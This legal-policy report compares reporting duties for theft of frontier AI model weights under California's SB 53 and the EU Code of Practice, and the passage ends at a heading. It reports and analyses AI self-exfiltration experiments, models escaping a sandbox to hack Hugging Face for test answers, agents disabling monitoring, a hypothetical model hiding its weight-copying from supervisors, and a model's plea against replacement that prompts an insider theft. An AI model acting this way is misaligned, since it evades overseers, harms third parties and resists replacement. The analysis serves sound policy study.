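# Reporting the theft of frontier AI model weights under EU, California and Chinese law

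## Model weights, how they can be taken, and how reporting duties work

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, mostly keep the weights secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. Governments have begun to require AI developers to report certain dangerous events, and three sets of rules are relevant to a theft of weights: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53; the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice; and China's data and cybersecurity rules. As of early December 2026, these rules differ on when a developer must report such a theft to the authorities.

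### What a thief gets

California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" of a frontier model that is adjusted in training and helps turn inputs into outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

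A thief who copies the weights still needs software and a server with many specialised chips to run a model of this size. Most casual thieves could not do this, but a state, a rival company or a criminal group that can rent the machines could. Some time may therefore pass before anyone uses the copy.

Stolen model weights, like leaked customer records, cannot be recalled, but a thief can also run them. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. Whoever holds a stolen copy can remove the trained refusals and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a legitimate company towards caution. The developer cannot correct the copy or switch it off. A former US export rule, quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible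 For Preventing Software Theft*, controlled weights for the same reason: once stolen, they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously."

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The real cases below therefore involve similar events, and they mainly show the boundaries between different kinds of event.

### Five kinds of unauthorized event

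The simplest case is an outsider who breaks into a developer's systems and copies the weights out, which security specialists call exfiltration. The size of the weights makes this harder. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), an attacker must move much more data out of a data centre to steal weights than to steal individual customers' records. An intruder may also get in without reaching the weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, but the intrusion is not believed to have exposed training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

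Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders must gain. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets include much besides weights, so the indictment is better evidence of how an insider could take weights than of weights being taken. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insider threats and weight exfiltration as separate risks, which makes sense because a disloyal employee can misuse a model without copying it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises a five-level security scale that puts stopping insiders on the same level as stopping cybercrime syndicates.

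A company may know that someone had access to a model but have no proof of copying. "Access" can mean getting into the place where the weights are stored, or merely using the model by sending it prompts and reading its replies while the weights stay put. The best-known breach of 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was apparently of the second kind. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how members of a private online forum reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment, and nobody reported that weights had left. Had the intruders reached the storage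 itself, it would have been harder to tell whether they had taken the weights, since a missing record of copying can mean that nobody copied the file or that nobody recorded it. SB 53 does not depend entirely on proof of copying, because it names access to weights, modification of them and exfiltration as three separate acts.

Modification, or tampering, means altering the weights, which an intruder can do without taking a copy. The altered model may behave differently from the one that passed its safety tests, and the danger is that the owner keeps running, and perhaps selling, it. Corrupting a model's training data can have the same result. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for checking training data for signs of such corruption.

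In self-exfiltration, the model itself copies its weights. Until recently this was a hypothetical worry. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, tested three Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Each broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, copied its weights and the software needed to run them onto it, and started a working replica, which then did the same to another target. The paper also tested two closed models, which were given a Qwen model's weights to copy instead of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 much less often. These results show that models can carry out the steps, but not that a closed model could get hold of its own weights inside a well-defended company, because the Qwen weights were public and the targets were built to be breakable.

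An incident in July 2026 came closer to ordinary company conditions. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's detailed account, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, describes stolen credentials and the use of another company's servers, but no copying of the models' own weights. A model can act outside its sandbox without its weights being moved.

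A theft can also fit more than one category. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical lead security engineer, Marcus, who has grown attached to an AI system. After the system expresses sadness that a newer version will replace it, he plans to move its weights to his personal server. This would be insider theft because Marcus would copy the weights, but the model's words would have prompted it. If the developer had to choose either "insider" or "model" on a reporting form, either answer would be misleading.

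### Distillation, and models that are already public

News reports often speak of "stealing" a model when nobody has taken any weights. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Laboratories routinely do this with their own models, but according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models through fraudulent accounts and resellers, in breach of the owners' terms.

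Training a student model on a teacher's answers is different from stealing the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, which its developer had to train, and it reproduces the teacher only as far as the collected answers allow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of such models may not hold up over time, Axios reported. The teacher's owner also keeps some control. It can close suspect accounts, and the agencies recommended that companies quietly give such accounts worse answers. That defence works only because the answers come from the owner's servers, so it is useless against someone who holds the weights. The advisory's terms can cause confusion, because it classifies this conduct under a framework for attacks on AI systems that has a stage called "exfiltration", although only the model's answers leave the owner's servers.

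Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a later theft would add almost no danger. Closed-weight models are available only through an app or a paid interface. An open-weight release has much the same consequences as a theft, because users can remove safeguards and the developer cannot take the file back, but the developer has chosen those consequences and has had the chance to test the model beforehand. Open weights matter for a comparison that includes China because Bengio and colleagues name the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba among the important publishers of them. They estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, which suggests that a stolen model loses its advantage over public models fairly quickly.

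There are two exceptions. A model that its developer intends to publish is still closed until its release date, and someone who takes it early gets it before testing is complete. Tampering is no less serious for an open model, because if an intruder alters the official file, everyone who later downloads it receives the altered version.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty requires someone to tell an authority about an event. Lawmakers have to decide who must report, which events count, how long the person has, who receives the report, who else may see it and what the penalty is for failing to report. A gap in any one of these rules can leave a theft unreported.

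SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power they use, or intend to use, in training. The EU's duties apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the model that carried out most of the July intrusion was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. A duty that falls only on developers also misses others who might notice a theft first, such as a cloud company or the contractor in the Mythos affair.

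A reporting duty's trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory, is usually set by a definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that most of those written for policy require harm that has already occurred, while others also count events that could have caused harm. Weight theft fits awkwardly into either group because the owner's loss is complete as soon as the weights are copied out, but the public has not yet been harmed. The theft will therefore count as an incident under a rule written around security, but only as a near miss under one written around injury.

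*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, made a reasonable case for narrow triggers. It favoured starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that reports would be consistent and comprehensive. The drawback is that the authority learns nothing from compulsory reports about anything outside that set. The report also proposed voluntary reporting, which would help only if a company whose weights had been stolen chose to report the theft. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect information on near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

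How soon a theft must be reported depends on when the deadline starts running, as well as on its length. Suppose a thief copies a model on 1 March, the developer discovers the theft on 1 June, and the law allows fifteen days from discovery. A report on 16 June would be on time, but the thief would already have had the model for 107 days. The period might start even later if the law counts from when the developer confirms the theft or learns that it has hurt someone. With a short deadline, the first report will contain guesses, so some laws let the developer correct it afterwards.

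What can happen after a theft is reported depends on who receives the report. Police can look for the thief, a cybersecurity agency can warn other developers, and an AI regulator can examine how the company protected its model. None of them can do much with a report that only another authority has, so the rules on sharing reports between authorities matter nearly as much as who receives them first.

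A theft report may describe the weakness that the thief used, so a developer will write more frankly if rivals and other attackers cannot read it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts confidential reports to government to protect proprietary information. But the public may then never learn of the theft, since, as KQED rightly stresses, notifying California's emergency office does not inform the public.

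The penalty for not reporting matters more here than in many other fields because, unlike a car crash, the copying of a file may have no witnesses outside the company. A developer that admits to losing its weights also risks its customers' trust and its share price. OpenAI's handling of the 2023 intrusion shows how a company may reason when it treats disclosure as its own choice. ITPro reports that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because no customer or partner data was stolen and the hacker seemed to be a private individual without government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, saw implications for national security, because a state such as China could have got in just as easily. The company's decision rested partly on its own guess about who the intruder was, which no outside authority could check.

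The question is which authority, if any, would learn of a theft in time to act before it causes harm. Such an authority could warn other developers, search for the thief or prepare for an attack. Suppose someone has copied the weights of a closed frontier model and the developer has noticed, but nobody has been killed or injured yet. In outline, California's law makes the theft reportable only once it has led to death or injury. The EU's rules treat the theft itself as a reportable cybersecurity breach, and China's rules grade it as a data or network security incident.

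## California: theft is reportable once it leads to death or injury

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law recognises four categories of incident. The category that deals with weights covers a theft only if it has killed or injured someone. The other three cover few other thefts, except perhaps where a model has copied itself.

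### The four categories of incident

Theft fits most naturally in the category of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) for unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights. This category covers only an event "that results in death or bodily injury". That condition is better read as applying to all three acts than to exfiltration alone, because it comes after the phrase about model weights, which all three share. If it limited only exfiltration, access would be reportable even if it hurt nobody, and the condition would have no effect, since nobody can copy weights without access to them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, also count this category among three that require actual harm.

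An injury to one person is enough to make a theft reportable, even if the injury is minor. Financial damage does not count in this category, however large it is. The injury must also result from the theft, which may be hard for a developer to recognize because the thief runs the copy on machines the developer cannot monitor. The developer may read about a death in the news without knowing that its model was involved.

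Property damage does count in the category for harm from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

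- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of property includes intangible property, which raises the question of whether losing the weights could itself be the billion-dollar harm. Theft by a person would not qualify, because the model has not done any of the three things. If the model copies itself out, it has arguably evaded control, and the answer depends on how much the developer has lost, given that it still has the original. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is below the threshold. A drop in the company's share price would not make up the difference, because lost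 equity value does not count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. A developer could reach a higher figure by counting lost sales, but it is unlikely to volunteer an argument that would require it to report.

In practice, this category covers a theft only after someone has used the stolen model to do enormous damage. The developer would probably have to report the theft if the model ran an autonomous cyberattack that cost banks $2 billion and injured nobody, but not if the attack cost them $900 million.

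SB 53 also covers "loss of control" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. A developer that cannot switch off a stolen copy has lost control of it in the ordinary sense, and a model that moves itself to an outside server is a clearer case. But here too, the loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, so this category does not cover a theft that has hurt nobody.

Only the deception category does not require harm. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This might cover a model that exfiltrates itself, but it does not cover a human thief who deceives the developer. Suppose that a model working on an ordinary coding task switches off the logs on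 a storage server, copies its weights to a rented machine and tells its supervisors that the task went normally. It has deceived the developer and defeated the monitoring outside a test, and a copy that nobody controls could plausibly increase catastrophic risk. If the same model had used a password that an engineer carelessly gave it and had left the logs running, the developer could argue that it deceived nobody.

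The hypothetical case of Marcus, the security engineer who plans to take a model home after it expresses sadness about being replaced, would be even harder to classify. The model's words would have to count as a deceptive technique against the developer, and it may be impossible to tell whether they were.

### Fifteen days or twenty-four hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering the incident. Discovering a theft does not start this period. In the earlier example, a thief copies a model on 1 March and the developer notices on 1 June. On 1 September an attack using the stolen model kills a hospital patient, and on 1 December investigators trace the attack to the model. The theft became a critical safety incident in September, but the developer learned this only in December. Its report is due on 16 December, 290 days after the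 theft and more than six months after the developer discovered the theft.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies if the developer finds that a critical safety incident carries "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A theft by a person is not a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so the deadline does not apply before then, even if a terrorist group has the weights and may attack within days. For most stolen weights, the 24-hour rule can therefore only speed up a warning about further harm. Deceptive self-exfiltration can be a critical safety incident from the outset, so a developer that saw imminent danger in it would have to report it within 24 hours.

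The developer sends the urgent notice to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads the law as still requiring the developer to report to Cal OES within 15 days.

### What Cal OES receives and who can read it

Developers and members of the public can both report through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A contractor or cloud company that noticed a theft could therefore use it, although the law requires Cal OES to review only developers' reports. A report must include the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

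A company that wants to report a theft voluntarily before anyone is hurt has no truthful reason to give for that last item. It may also worry that its report could become public. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request government documents. That exemption does not clearly cover a report about a theft that is not a critical safety incident, so the company might have to rely on another one. The law expressly encourages voluntary reports about models too small to meet its definition of a frontier model, but it does not do the same for thefts that have not caused injury.

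Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must also produce an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year for the Legislature and the governor. Cal OES may in future accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. It may do this even if the federal rule does not require reports to California, in which case the state would depend on the federal government to tell it about incidents.

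The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, so for the smallest such company the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty the committee describes does not apply to them. Developers of any size face no penalty for not reporting a theft that causes no death or injury, because no reporting rule covers it.

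### The duty to publish how weights are protected

SB 53 also addresses theft through prevention. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes both disloyal employees and hackers. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may redact details to protect its trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years.

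The developer must also comply with its published framework, and the $1 million penalty applies if it does not. A theft could therefore expose a violation, for example if the framework promised that no single employee could copy the weights and one did. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of the theft, and the publication duty does not require the developer to tell him. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, so it could not announce that its safeguards had held if they had not, though it could still stay silent.

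A developer's framework alone could in principle fill the gap. If the developer promised in it to notify Cal OES of any theft of weights, the duty to comply with the framework would make that promise enforceable. An earlier version of the bill required companies to describe whom they would notify of a critical safety incident and how soon. The enacted law requires them to describe only how they identify and respond to one.

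Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These might mention that a model could copy itself out of the company's systems, since the assessments have to cover models that circumvent oversight. But because they summarize risks, a company could complete one without mentioning that an outsider had stolen a model's weights.

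### Models below the computing threshold

All of these rules concern "frontier models", which SB 53 defines as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the original run took 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning added 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. A model can qualify before it is released. But if a thief takes a saved copy of an unfinished model when training has used only 8 × 10^25 operations, the copy is arguably not yet a frontier model.

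The threshold may exclude some models that one would expect a frontier law to cover. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that training for most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If his count includes all the stages that the statute adds together, those models are not frontier models under SB 53.

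Every category of critical safety incident refers to a frontier model, so none of them covers a model below the threshold. If someone stole the weights of one of these Claude models and used them to kill people, SB 53 would only encourage Anthropic to report it. Anthropic may have trained other models above the threshold, but that wouldn't change the result, because the duty depends on the model involved in the incident. The requirement to publish how weights are protected also applies only to frontier models. Cal OES couldn't easily tell from outside which models are covered, since public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, according to Kaplan.

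The law's threshold may go out of date, so by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The Legislature would have to pass any change.

### How the injury condition entered the bill

The requirement of death or injury was added to SB 53 between 8 July and 5 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was expanding it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, has the same title as the September analysis but covers the bill as it stood on 8 July. That version treated unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of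 model weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt. The September analysis covers the text of 5 September, which includes the requirement.

| Category | Bill as of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration; any foundation model | The same acts, but only for a frontier model and only if death or bodily injury results |
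| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or $1 billion in damage | The number of people falls to 50 |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but the conduct must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

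The injury condition therefore entered the bill between the July hearing and 5 September. None of the amendments that the committee described in July narrowed the weights category. In its September analysis, the committee attributes a long list of later changes to a wish "to address opposition concerns". One of them limits certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee does not name the opponents who wanted the harm requirement or explain why injury was a suitable test for stolen weights. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's overall weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

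The change from "foundation model" to "frontier model" also narrowed the reporting duty. Under the July wording, a company that had trained one model using more than 10^26 operations would have had to report the theft of any of its foundation models, including smaller ones. If Anthropic had trained one model of that size, the July wording would have covered the Claude models that the enacted law leaves out.

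The committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July because New York's comparable bill had a 72-hour deadline and because it doubted that the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports, could respond quickly to an imminent threat. Its example was a developer that discovers its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. Since theft alone was then an incident, a developer that lost its weights to a dangerous group would also have had to alert law enforcement within a day. Later amendments kept the 24-hour rule but excluded most of the thefts for which it would have been useful. The September analysis repeats the bioweapon example, although help with a weapon that nobody has used does not fit easily into any category of the enacted law.

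### The case for a narrow trigger

Supporters of the bill presented its restraint as a virtue. Wiener described the reportable events as "carefully defined", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" in September. Much of this emphasis on restraint stems from SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding bill of 2024. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the working group he then convened, favoured a tightly defined set of reportable harms. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature calls for targeted interventions that balance the technology's benefits against material risks. On this view, it is better to pass a modest law that produces some evidence than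 to propose an ambitious one that the governor will not sign.

Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds. In its letter, the company favored disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the new rules would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote a joint letter opposing the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. They objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential risk summaries sent to Cal OES, so that transparency "could unintentionally make us less safe". The bill already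 contained the injury condition when they wrote the letter, but the committee's excerpts include no direct defense of that condition.

These arguments support a cautious reporting rule better than they support an injury requirement. A company may be able to establish that someone copied its weights long before it knows what the thief has done with them, so waiting for an injury does not solve the problem of incomplete facts. Letting companies amend their reports, as SB 53 does, addresses that problem more directly. Secrecy is a stronger concern for theft, because a report may describe a weakness the company has not yet repaired, but a report filed after a death would raise the same concern.

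An injury test does set a clear threshold and keep the number of reports small. The July wording covered any unauthorized access, however minor, to the weights of any foundation model that a large developer owned. An employee who opened the wrong folder might have triggered a report to the state. Requiring an injury excludes such cases, but it also excludes the theft of an entire frontier model unless the theft leads to death or injury.

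### The Hugging Face intrusion and the state's lawsuit

SB 53's threshold has been publicly tested only once, in an incident that did not involve stolen weights. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI's researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw.

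Nobody was physically injured and the financial harm was limited, so Arnold and Llerena set aside the three categories that require harm and examined the one on deception. They thought each of its elements was open to argument. The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass with stolen answers, or may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The test measured hacking ability and, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an intrusion that did little damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. They concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the law required a report. They also objected more generally that nobody can judge deception or increased risk without the details that a report is supposed to supply.

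The state came to a firmer conclusion, saying that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is the state's position, not a court ruling, but developers will probably take notice of it. The incident might well have been reportable under the July 2025 wording, which counted loss of control if it damaged someone's rights in money or property, because the intrusion imposed costs on Hugging Face.

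The precedent is discouraging for self-exfiltration, because a model that escaped from a test in the same way and also copied its own weights would raise the same doubts about deception and the purpose of the test. The case that catastrophic risk had increased would be stronger, since a copy would remain outside the developer's control after the original was shut down. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed conduct closer to the deception category. Agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES, the public records exemption would keep it from public view.

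California's response to the intrusion has gone well beyond SB 53's reporting rules. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now wants a tougher version of it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the remaining tasks.

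On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal doctrine against conduct that endangers the community (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up its profits from them and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

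The complaint also suggests how much SB 53's reporting duty can miss. According to Smalley, it alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but they show an attorney general using his general powers to investigate events that SB 53 did not make reportable. He had a starting point because Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed and announced the intrusion. When someone steals weights, the victim is the developer, and if it says nothing, the Attorney General may have no reason to send a subpoena.

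## European Union: theft is reportable as a cybersecurity breach

A developer that has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must report the theft of a frontier model's weights within five days of learning about it, even if the theft has injured nobody. The AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, probably does not require that report, so early notice in Europe depends a good deal on which companies have signed the Code.

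The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of systemic-risk models, its term for the most capable ones. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, but sets no number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the deadlines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts whom the Commission appointed, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter.

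### Four categories and their deadlines

Under the ninth of the chapter's ten commitments, the deadline for the first report of a serious incident depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within | Among the harms in the AI Act's own definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
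| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

Developers have half as long to report a theft as they do to report a death. The shorter deadline makes some sense because an intruder may still be inside the developer's systems when the first report is due.

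The five days start when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". In a theft, that is in effect the day the developer learns that someone has gained access to the weights. A reasonable suspicion that the model is connected with the breach is enough. In the running example, the theft happens on 1 March and the developer notices it on 1 June, so the report is due on 6 June. That is only ten days sooner than under a fifteen-day deadline, which is little compared with the three months in which nobody noticed. It matters much more that the developer does not have to wait for an injury before reporting.

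The wording fits theft awkwardly because every category describes an incident that the model's involvement "led to". That suits a model that copies itself or hacks another company, but when a person steals the weights, the model has not caused the incident. A developer could therefore argue that the commitment does not cover ordinary theft. But the Code's glossary defines exfiltration as something that either the model or an "unauthorised actor" can do, and on the developer's reading, "unauthorised actor" would cover only thieves whom the model had helped.

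### What counts as exfiltration

The glossary's definition covers gaining access to a model's weights or "associated assets" in their secure storage, as well as moving them out of it. A developer must therefore report an intruder who reached the storage even if it cannot tell from its logs whether he copied anything. The Code does not define "associated assets", which could plausibly include the software needed to run the model. The definition does not mention tampering by name, but an intruder must gain access to weights before he can alter them. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials apparently never reached the stored weights, so their conduct would have to count as some other kind of serious breach.

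Theft by an employee is a harder case, because an engineer may be authorized to open the storage but not to take a copy home. The Code elsewhere treats disgruntled employees as a threat to the weights, and signatories accept that they must interpret its terms in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. On that basis, the theft planned by Marcus, the engineer attached to his AI system, would be reportable, and nobody would need to decide whether he or the model was to blame.

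The word "serious" does not seem to exempt minor thefts, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers. Exfiltration is then always a serious cybersecurity breach, and "serious" limits only the other kinds, such as a hacker gaining access to a staff forum. An employee who opens the wrong folder may therefore technically trigger a report, as under the July 2025 version of SB 53. However, the Code lets the level of detail match the severity of the incident, so a trivial case might need only a few lines.

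### From the first report to the last

The initial report must cover seven points, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material shows the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or intends to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

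A developer that lacks some of this information notes what is missing and files anyway. In the first week after a theft, it might report that no harm is known. The last point could be the most useful, because the developer can recommend that the AI Office warn other companies about the weakness the thief used.

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days of resolution, adding an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found in its monitoring. If the developer in the example files on 6 June, its first update is due by 4 July. If it finishes its corrective measures on 1 August, the final report is due by 30 September.

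An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the developer's updates could end while the thief is still running the model. The root-cause analysis must also describe the model outputs that led to the incident, but a theft carried out by a human involves no such outputs. The drafters seem to have designed the form mainly for incidents caused by a model's behaviour.

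The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents under these requirements on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect them. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the Commission could tell American officials about a theft in San Francisco that SB 53 did not require the company to report to California.

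The AI Office may also learn of a theft, more slowly, through a Model Report. A signatory must give the AI Office this report before putting a model on the market, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report when something materially undermines that justification. The Code's examples include near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that near misses appear in the Code but not in the AI Act. A foiled theft could be a near miss, and so could a completed theft if the developer insisted that it was not a serious incident. But the company need only update the report within a "reasonable amount of time", and it has up to five business days after approving the update to send it to the AI Office.

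### Whether the Act alone would require a report

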